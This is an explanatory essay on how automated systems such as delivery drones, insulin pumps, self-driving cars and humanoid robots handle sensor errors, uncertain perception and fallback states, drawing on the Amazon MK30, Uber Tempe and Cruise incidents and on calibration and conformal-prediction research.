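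Amazon's MK30 delivery drones had a similar problem with altitude. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, describes two crashes on 16 December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone had dropped off a package and was returning to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone cut its power at 183 feet over a taxiway and also fell.

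RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of two Amazon drone crashes, gives the probable cause as "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which resulted in the loss of power. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* attributes both crashes to incorrect altitude indications during a test of a software upgrade. A second drone would have been little use as a backup because both drones had the same weakness.

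Bloomberg went further, citing NTSB documents and three people familiar with the drone. According to the documents, the update had made the lidar sensors more prone to errors in rain, and the drones were flying in light rain. The lidar falsely indicated that the drones had landed, so the software shut down the propellers. The three people said the MK30 also lacked a backup that might have prevented the crashes. The previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushes in on landing. One of the people said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed.

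Amazon called the reporting misleading. Spokesperson Kate Kudrna said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found other ways to replicate the switches' function, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than the MK27, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

The role of rain is also in doubt. FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. Rain does not appear in the probable cause, and the RecallCheck record lists weather good enough for visual flight, though that would not rule out a light shower. The accounts agree on the false altitude and the software update, so the uncertainty is about what triggered the error.

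Bloomberg's sources make a reasonable argument about the switches. In the air, both prongs would have been extended, and under the MK27's rule they would have overridden the lidar. But the argument relies on an anonymous description of the older drone, and ice or mud could jam both switches. Amazon may also have had a reason to remove them, since it designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet. Kudrna later said that the company now used multiple sensor inputs so that one false lidar reading could not cause an accident. That change suggests that the design had relied too heavily on lidar, whether or not squat switches were the best remedy.

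Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025. It said dust around Phoenix, Arizona, could in extremely rare cases cause a false altitude reading, although this had never caused a safety event in service. According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, Amazon said the Pendleton crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. On 12 March, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a test plan that covered updates to the altitude sensing, and deliveries resumed around the end of the month.

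### Two drones and one crane

A correct observation can also become false over time. On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the board's records, gives the sequence of events for the first drone and has a separate record for the second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area and find no obstructions |
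| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Before a flight, Amazon's planning system generates routes that avoid known obstacles such as buildings and power lines. Ground crews normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up within about an hour after the morning scan, so the drones could have flown for about four hours before the next one. Both drones were following a route at about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet. Nobody was hit, but both drones suffered substantial damage and a battery caught fire on the ground.

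The drones' own sensors did not prevent either collision, even though Amazon had used construction cranes in its testing. The NTSB's factual reports do not explain why or give a probable cause. The first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 feet, but the crane operator estimated that the impacts happened at 150 to 165 feet. The operator may have misjudged the height, the drone may have descended just before impact, or its altitude reading may have been wrong.

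The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. The reports do not say what Amazon's staff knew by then. A rule grounding every drone after an unexplained loss of contact would have prevented the second collision, but it would also stop deliveries for some harmless radio faults. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, an aggregator's summary, says that Amazon's internal review found no system fault and that the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. Both views could be right, because a system with no faults can still rely on a map that is three hours old.

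Other MK30s have hit obstacles closer to the ground. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) covers a February 2025 test in which Amazon staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 descended away from the other drone and struck the cart. In November 2025, another MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a garden in Waco, Texas, and then landed by itself. *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo* (Jackson and Cooper, 2026) reports that one crashed a year later after a delivery near Detroit. It had hit overhead lines, according to *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026), and the FAA opened an investigation. Cables are difficult for lidars and cameras to detect because they reflect little light and fill few pixels. If a sensor misses one, its data show clear air, which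 is usually believable.

### Pressure on a glucose sensor

In automated insulin delivery, a sleeping patient can cause a false low reading by lying on the glucose sensor. The pressure restricts blood flow to the tissue around the sensor, so glucose falls there but not in the rest of the body. Clinicians call this a compression low. The pump reduces or suspends insulin, as it should for a real low. When the patient rolls over, the reading recovers, but the patient has missed some insulin and their glucose rises.

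Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes this pattern in a ten-year-old boy who used a FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor with a YpsoPump and the CamAPS FX app. Over 14 days, his carers had to intervene on 12 nights and gave 18 manual correction doses. By the time they gave a correction, the sensor had often recovered and the pump had resumed its automatic doses, so together the doses could give him too much insulin. The carers therefore watched him for another 90 to 120 minutes in case his glucose fell too far. They also became less responsive to alarms after so many false ones.

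This single case report cannot show how common the problem is. Altnickel does not report blood tests that would separate false lows from real ones among the 14 low-glucose events. Altnickel also does not say whether the boy's sensors came from the batches that Abbott recalled for false low readings. The boy's overall glucose control improved during the two weeks, so the case is not evidence that he would have been better off without the pump.

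Engineers have been working on ways to detect pressure-induced sensor errors automatically for more than a decade, and Altnickel cites a 2014 paper by Baysal, Cameron and colleagues on a method for use in an artificial pancreas. An obvious starting point is to check how fast the reading changes. If it falls from 7 to 3.5 millimoles per litre in ten minutes, in a child who is asleep and has had no recent insulin dose, pressure on the sensor is a more likely explanation than a real fall. Dismissing a real low is more dangerous than accepting a false one, because the pump keeps delivering insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low. If the software accepts a false low as real, the patient loses some insulin and wakes with high glucose. Designers therefore have good reason to accept many false lows, and a detector needs testing on many nights of data from many patients, including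 enough real lows to measure how often it dismisses one.

Another approach is to make the insulin itself respond to glucose. *A Wearable, Dual Closed‐loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pump controlled by a sensor and an algorithm that delivers insulin bound to a polymer, which releases the insulin faster when glucose is high. This chemical reaction does not depend on the sensor, so it provides a second safeguard. In diabetic rats, glucose stayed in the normal range 98.8 per cent of the time, against 92.1 per cent with a conventional closed loop, and the time with glucose too low fell from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent. These figures do not isolate the effect of false readings. The design also mainly addresses false high readings that lead to an overdose. After a false low, the polymer can release only the insulin that the pump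 has already delivered.

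## How should a machine act when it is unsure what it sees?

A machine can fail even when all its sensors work. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system recorded no sensor failure. But the software never classified her consistently, and it was poorly designed to handle that uncertainty.

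### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's decisions from the car's own data.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
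| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal, so the software normally predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as a new object with no known movement.

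The software was unsure how to label the object. A few seconds of positions would have shown it moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever it was, but the software discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Even a steady "pedestrian" label might not have been enough, because the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere only by tracking the person consistently. Yet Uber knew that people crossed there. It trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

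At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and classed the situation as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the design allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not warn her when that second began. When the second ended, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 kilometres an hour).

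### What braking could have done

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The recorded speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at once at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed, its speed *v* at that point would have been given by

*v*² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60,

which makes *v* about 7.8 metres per second, or roughly 17 mph. The car would have had about a fifth of the energy it had at 39 mph.

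This estimate ignores the time brakes take to build up force and the system's jerk limit, which let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than it had. With the jerk limit included, the estimated impact speed is between 30 and 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have helped much less than the simple estimate suggests. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 or 23 mph.

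Slowing earlier would have worked about as well as braking hard. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 metres away. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared from there would have cut its speed to about 23 mph by the point of impact. The car would also have arrived a second later, and by then the woman would have walked more than a metre further.

That extra time also mattered when Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. In 17 of 20 simulated variations of the woman's movement, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a physical test supports them. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same car model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

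### The operator and the company

The NTSB listed the operator first in its probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

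The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

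The operator's phone use explains the crash well, since an attentive driver would probably have avoided it or made it less severe, but it is less useful as a guide to prevention. Uber's design relied on the operator in the situations its software handled worst, and the NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. A company that depends on a human monitor has to plan for lapses of attention. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored attention in real time and stopped suppressing emergency braking. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

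### When to brake for a doubtful object

Uber had suppressed braking because it feared false alarms. That fear was reasonable, as a short calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that an obstacle is real, *L*(false) the loss from braking for nothing, and *L*(hit) the loss from a collision. If braking would prevent the collision, the expected loss from braking is (1 − *p*)·*L*(false), and the expected loss from driving on is *p*·*L*(hit). The car should therefore brake when

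*p* > *L*(false) / (*L*(false) + *L*(hit)).

If a collision is 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A car that brakes for objects exactly at the threshold will stop needlessly about 999 times out of 1,000.

Suppose a car in a city meets 200 doubtful shapes an hour, such as steam, shadows and plastic bags, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of being a real obstacle. Under the rule, the car would brake to a stop for all 200, though on average only one stop every two and a half hours would be necessary. Frequent checks add to the problem, as they do with alarm limits on a single sensor.

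Needless stops can also hurt people, which raises *L*(false). Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false braking, but they show that a driver following an automated car may fail to stop in time. If the risk to people behind makes a needless emergency stop one-fiftieth as bad as a collision, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent.

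A car can also respond more mildly by easing off. Suppose that a collision does 1,000 units of harm and easing off needlessly does 0.05. If easing off would prevent half the expected harm from a collision, it is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds about 0.01 per cent. The car could then slow gently on slight suspicion and brake hard only on stronger evidence.

Waiting for more evidence makes sense as long as the car can still stop afterwards. Uber's one-second wait began only when the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. If the obstacle was real, the wait was almost certain to make the outcome worse.

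*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for deciding which detections a camera system should keep. If a designer will accept λ false alarms to avoid one missed object, the system should keep any detection whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 1,000 gives the 0.1 per cent threshold again. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate, and a neural network's confidence score is often not an accurate probability.

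### Noise and ignorance

A network can give a probability of 50 per cent for two different reasons. One is that the outcome is unpredictable. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and no amount of training data will settle what she does this time. Engineers call this noise in the world aleatoric uncertainty. The other is that the network's training data included few objects like the one in front of it. This gap in what the model has learned is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training examples can reduce it.

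One common way to separate noise from ignorance is to train several networks and compare their answers. If they all output 50 per cent, the cause is probably noise. If their outputs range from 5 to 95 per cent, the cause is probably ignorance. But networks trained on the same data can share the same gaps and give the same wrong answer, much as two sensors of the same type can fail together.

A machine's ignorance can have different causes, which need different remedies. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector. It may fail on a rare sign because the training data included too few pictures of it, in which case it needs more data. It may also fail on a sign because the model did not learn it during training, in which case it needs a better model or better training. A Chinese sign is a separate case for a car built for Europe, because it lies outside the conditions the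 car was designed for.

A network's score may also fail to reflect poor viewing conditions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) address this for a self-parking car. They combine uncertainty about the data and the model with live measurements of conditions such as light, fog and rain. The estimated reliability of the obstacle detector can then fall in fog even if the detector's scores stay high. Engineers must list the relevant conditions in advance, so the method cannot account for any they overlook.

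### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. In the usual example, given in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. The braking rule depends on this match. A car with a braking threshold of 0.1 per cent will ignore objects it scores at 0.05 per cent. If one in 100 of those objects is real, the car should have braked for all of them. Such low scores are also hard to check, since 10,000 detections with a true probability of 0.1 per cent would include only about ten real objects.

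Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely a network's confidence scores match its accuracy. Researchers group detections by score, find the gap between each group's average score and the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If 100 detections have an average score of 0.9 but only 70 are correct, the gap is 0.2. Temperature scaling, a simple correction, divides the network's raw outputs by one number before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose that number using data with known answers that the network did not train on.

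This correction assumes that operating conditions resemble the data used to choose the number. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies detectors that use cameras and lidar, notes that corrections fitted in familiar conditions fail when conditions change. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) therefore adjusts the correction during operation, lowering confidence when a separate model detects unusual camera images. The researchers tested this method on a small physical car under four kinds of changed conditions.

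Calibration can also stay good while detection gets much worse. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them on a different dataset with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The table compares three of the detectors in clear conditions and at night. Accuracy is mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1.

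| Detector | Accuracy, clear | Fall in accuracy at night | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 54% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 63% | 0.44 | 0.58 |

YOLO11m's scores were as well calibrated at night as in daylight, but the share of people it found fell from 55 per cent to 36 per cent. Calibration error covers only the detections a system makes, so a person it misses adds nothing to the error.

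Darkness may not explain the whole drop, because the datasets differ in other ways and the night images contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses. The figure for people is more reliable because the night images contained 829 of them. YOLO11m also did slightly better in fog than on the original clear images, which suggests that changing datasets did not in itself reduce performance.

### Conformal prediction

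Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin with a stated success rate. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will be in one second, and its designers want a circle around each prediction to contain the person 90 per cent of the time. They collect 99 predictions with known outcomes and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around each new prediction.

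This works because a new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The prediction model does not have to be good, although a poor one produces larger circles.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. As *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains, this is weaker than the usual assumption that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. Even when exchangeability holds, the 90 per cent is an average, so a robot could succeed 98 per cent of the time in open squares and 60 per cent of the time in crowded doorways and still meet its overall target.

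Real machines often break the assumption. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to detect failures in a two-armed robot, explains that measurements taken close together tend to resemble each other, and that the data can shift as hardware wears, sensors drift or operators change their behaviour. *ENCP* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written directions, met its coverage target when the test and calibration episodes were exchangeable, but fell short when the robot moved from familiar places to new ones. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage could temporarily fall below the 90 per cent target in unfamiliar scenes, partly because the researchers had trimmed the safety regions to let the robot move.

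*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports average coverage of 90.9 per cent across five pedestrian scenes that the model had not trained on. The researchers used half of each new scene's test data for calibration, so the result shows that local calibration works, but not that the model would achieve the same coverage on arrival in a new place. In another test, they calibrated on slow traffic and applied the result to fast traffic. Coverage rose to 99.8 per cent because the faster vehicles moved more predictably.

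Taylor and colleagues tested a harder change, from clear days to night. They chose a score threshold for a camera detector so that it would miss no more than 20 per cent of objects on average. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the misses back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. That many false detections put a heavy load on the rest of the system, even though the car can avoid some unnecessary stops by checking whether an object persists and lies in its path.

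Lowering the threshold could not have recovered every missed object, because between 11 and 18 per cent of objects never produced a matching detection at any score the researchers kept. Using separate thresholds for different conditions also requires the car to identify which conditions it is in, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators failed to isolate fog.

They replaced weather-specific thresholds with a method that estimates the probability that each detection is real, without needing to know the weather. Its estimates were well calibrated on images from the same dataset as its training data. In fog images from another dataset, detections it rated at around 9 per cent were real 17 per cent of the time. A braking rule that relied on those estimates would ignore some objects it should brake for.

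Some methods are designed to adapt to changing conditions. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares recent errors with the calibration errors and switches to an adaptive method if they differ too much. This method enlarges the safety region after each miss and shrinks it after each success, which keeps the long-run miss rate near the target without assuming exchangeability. But it enlarges the region only after a miss, which may already be a collision if a car is near a pedestrian.

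### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Calibration and conformal prediction become unreliable when conditions change, so engineers also try to detect the change. Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs unlike the training data. One common method compares the network's internal description of an image with those of the training images and raises a warning if the distance to the nearest ones exceeds a limit.

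Treating unfamiliar inputs as a warning sign assumes that the network makes its mistakes on them and handles familiar inputs well. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue from earlier work that novelty is at best a rough guide to error. A runway detector may work at an unfamiliar airport and fail on a picture much like its training images. They therefore put inputs the model gets wrong in a separate category, "out of model scope", that needs its own monitor.

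Common methods of detecting novelty may not measure it well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many measure uncertainty or distance between internal features instead. A dark shape in the distance may trigger a warning because it is ambiguous, even if the object is familiar. A strange object may have the features that the network uses to tell cars from bicycles, so the network confidently classifies it as a car. The researchers found that larger models, more data and better estimates of the uncertainty caused by a model's limited knowledge did not remove the problem.

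In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested how well such warnings identify images in which a detector misses people. The detector alone found 64.3 per cent of the 10,777 people in 2,693 photographs. Each monitor then rejected images it classed as unsafe, with its threshold set to reject about 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. If a monitor detects failures well, the detector should find a much larger share of the people in the remaining images.

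| Monitor | People found in accepted images |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Three standard out-of-distribution methods | 65.1–65.5% |
| Monitor trained to predict missed people | 84.5% |

The standard methods barely helped. The trained monitor did much better because it had learned from tens of thousands of images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and treats a mismatch as a warning. But its advantage shrank on unfamiliar images, including drawings, paintings and scenes in bad weather. On these images, the detector found 34.2 per cent of the people in those the trained monitor accepted, and 32.8 per cent in those the best standard method accepted. The trained monitor therefore also depends on operating conditions that resemble its training data.

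Other monitors watch events over time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) compares vehicles' predicted and actual movements and looks for a lasting rise in prediction errors. As with a single sensor's alarm limit, reducing false alarms generally slows detection. Uber faced the same trade-off when it chose its one-second delay.

In Tempe, the software changed an object's label repeatedly over about four seconds while the object stayed in the road ahead. These changes showed that the classification was uncertain, without the need for an extra monitor. A rule that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing would have responded to this uncertainty, but it would also have slowed the car for some harmless objects.

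A monitor like the one Zimmermann and colleagues trained would still leave hard choices. In the original test images that the monitor accepted, the detector missed 15.5 per cent of people. If a car ran the monitor on ten images a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce a needless warning about every two seconds, unless the system combined evidence from several images.

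## What should the machine do when it cannot continue safely?

A warning that a machine may be wrong helps only if the machine has something safer to do. Designers have to choose that fallback in advance, along with the stable state it should end in, called the minimal risk condition. For a driverless car, this usually means stopping, preferably out of traffic. SAE J3016 defines the condition for road vehicles as a stable, stopped one that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest the car could have reached, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

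For medical devices, FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. If nothing detects the fault, the machine keeps operating.

### When stopping is safe

A robot arm behind a fence can simply stop. A relay cuts the power, brakes hold the joints, and the factory loses some production. The relay works even if the arm's computer has crashed, which is largely why engineers trust it.

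An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop when something breaks, and neither can a ventilator breathing for a patient. These machines must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep doing the essential part of their job after a failure. This requires spare equipment, such as a second flight computer or a backup battery, that will not fail from the same cause as the original.

Whether it is safe for a car to stop depends on where it is. Suppose a damaged car on a motorway needs 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder, and would otherwise stand in a fast lane for 20 minutes until someone collects it. Even if each second of driving is ten times as risky as each second of standing in the lane, driving to the shoulder carries a quarter of the risk of stopping there. If the damage is to the steering and each second of driving is 100 times as risky, the car should stop where it is.

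Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, built this trade-off into five levels of degraded operation, which it described in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish the day's work |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to base |
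| 3 | Degraded performance | Pull over, park and switch on the hazard lights |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in lane |

A car that can do less stops sooner and in a worse place. All five levels deal with damage to the car itself, but in October 2023 an undamaged Cruise car chose the wrong fallback because its software had misunderstood a collision.

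### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. When the light changed, both entered the junction. A pedestrian was crossing the far side against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise's filing includes a reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering firm it hired.

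| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
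| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | The car enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 kilometres an hour).

Exponent calculated that a brake command at the moment she landed would only just have avoided the first impact. It judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it concluded that, before the second movement, an attentive driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

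Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it was. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed where it was. To locate the impact, the software used its record of where nearby objects had been just before the collision. But the woman was so low and so close that the lidar detected only one raised leg, and the record placed her beside the car. The software therefore registered a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and ordered the car to pull over.

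A second error then set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the pull-over's requirement for a stopping place. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the incident, so this was largely a functional insufficiency. Pulling over might have been sensible after a scrape with another car. The car stopped because the woman's body held back a rear wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a safeguard for mechanical trouble that put the car into a degraded state. Without that safeguard, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

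### How much harm the fallback did

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which took Cruise's driverless taxis off the state's roads, says that the pull-over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, but Koopman has no doubt that it made the woman's injuries much worse. The published documents do not show which impact caused which injuries, but a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, which supports Koopman's view.

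The regulator also accused Cruise of hiding the second movement, because the video it saw ended at the first stop. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found that staff had tried to show the full video over poor internet connections, and found no proof of intent to mislead. It still faulted them for never mentioning the dragging aloud.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and states that the corrected software would have kept the car still. The correction deals with pedestrians low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman recommends a broader rule that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. He considers a brief wait for remote staff worth the disruption. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already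 pulling over after standing still for a twentieth of a second.

The threshold rule for braking at uncertain objects also applies to moving again after a stop. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. Cruise's software treated any object it could not identify as a possible person, so there was no basis for assuming the chance was that low.

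Cruise had a reason to get its cars out of the way quickly. It had drawn criticism when its stalled taxis blocked streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved too readily.

### Robots that fall without power

A two-legged robot must keep balancing to stay upright, so if an emergency stop cuts its power, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. If a rigid pole 1.6 metres tall tips over about its foot, its top hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* is the pole's length. This is about 6.9 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A robot's joints would buckle and slow the fall, but nobody should stand closer to it than its height.

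One alternative is for the robot to stop walking but keep balancing under power, as the Siemens robot with the light curtain does. This is quick, but leaves a powered machine beside a person. The robot can also kneel or sit before it cuts the power, which leaves it in a much more stable position but takes longer. If kneeling takes two seconds, someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres, so the sensors have to detect people from further away. A third possibility is to keep people out of range and accept that the robot will sometimes fall, which gives up much of the benefit of a robot that can work among them.

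Balancing and kneeling both depend on the robot's motors, sensors and control software. The relay on a fenced arm is useful because it doesn't need any of these. If the balance software has failed, a controlled stop may be impossible, and cutting the power makes the robot fall. Designers therefore need either a backup controller good enough to lower the robot safely or a clear space around it.

No international standard yet settles how to do this. ISO/CD 25785-1 is a committee draft on industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. In mid-2026, ISO listed it at stage 30.20, which means that consultation within the committee had begun. The draft covers robots on legs or wheels in workplaces closed to the public, but not in homes or other non-industrial settings. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular jobs.

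Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes the process from the point of view of a company in the working group. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. One dispute is over how prescriptive the standard should be. The group aims to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. That would allow all three ways of stopping, but each manufacturer would have to prove that its own way works.

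### Preset doses and lost radio links

A medical device that loses its sensor often cannot stop safely. The FDA describes a device that switches to a preset dose and alerts the user. Similarly, the CamAPS pump returns to its background insulin rate when the app fails. That rate can seriously harm the user if it is too high after exercise.

Suppose an insulin controller has suspended delivery because its user's glucose is falling after a run, and then the sensor comes loose. The pump returns to a background rate of 0.8 units an hour. Over two hours it delivers 1.6 units that the controller might have withheld. If each unit lowers this person's glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, the eventual difference is 4 millimoles per litre, enough to leave the user at a dangerous 3 instead of a comfortable 7.

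FDA therefore wants the device to show the user, along with an alarm, why it changed mode, how much drug it had delivered, how the patient's vital signs had been changing and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter what they gave in the meantime. Otherwise an insulin controller would leave a manual injection out of its estimate of insulin on board.

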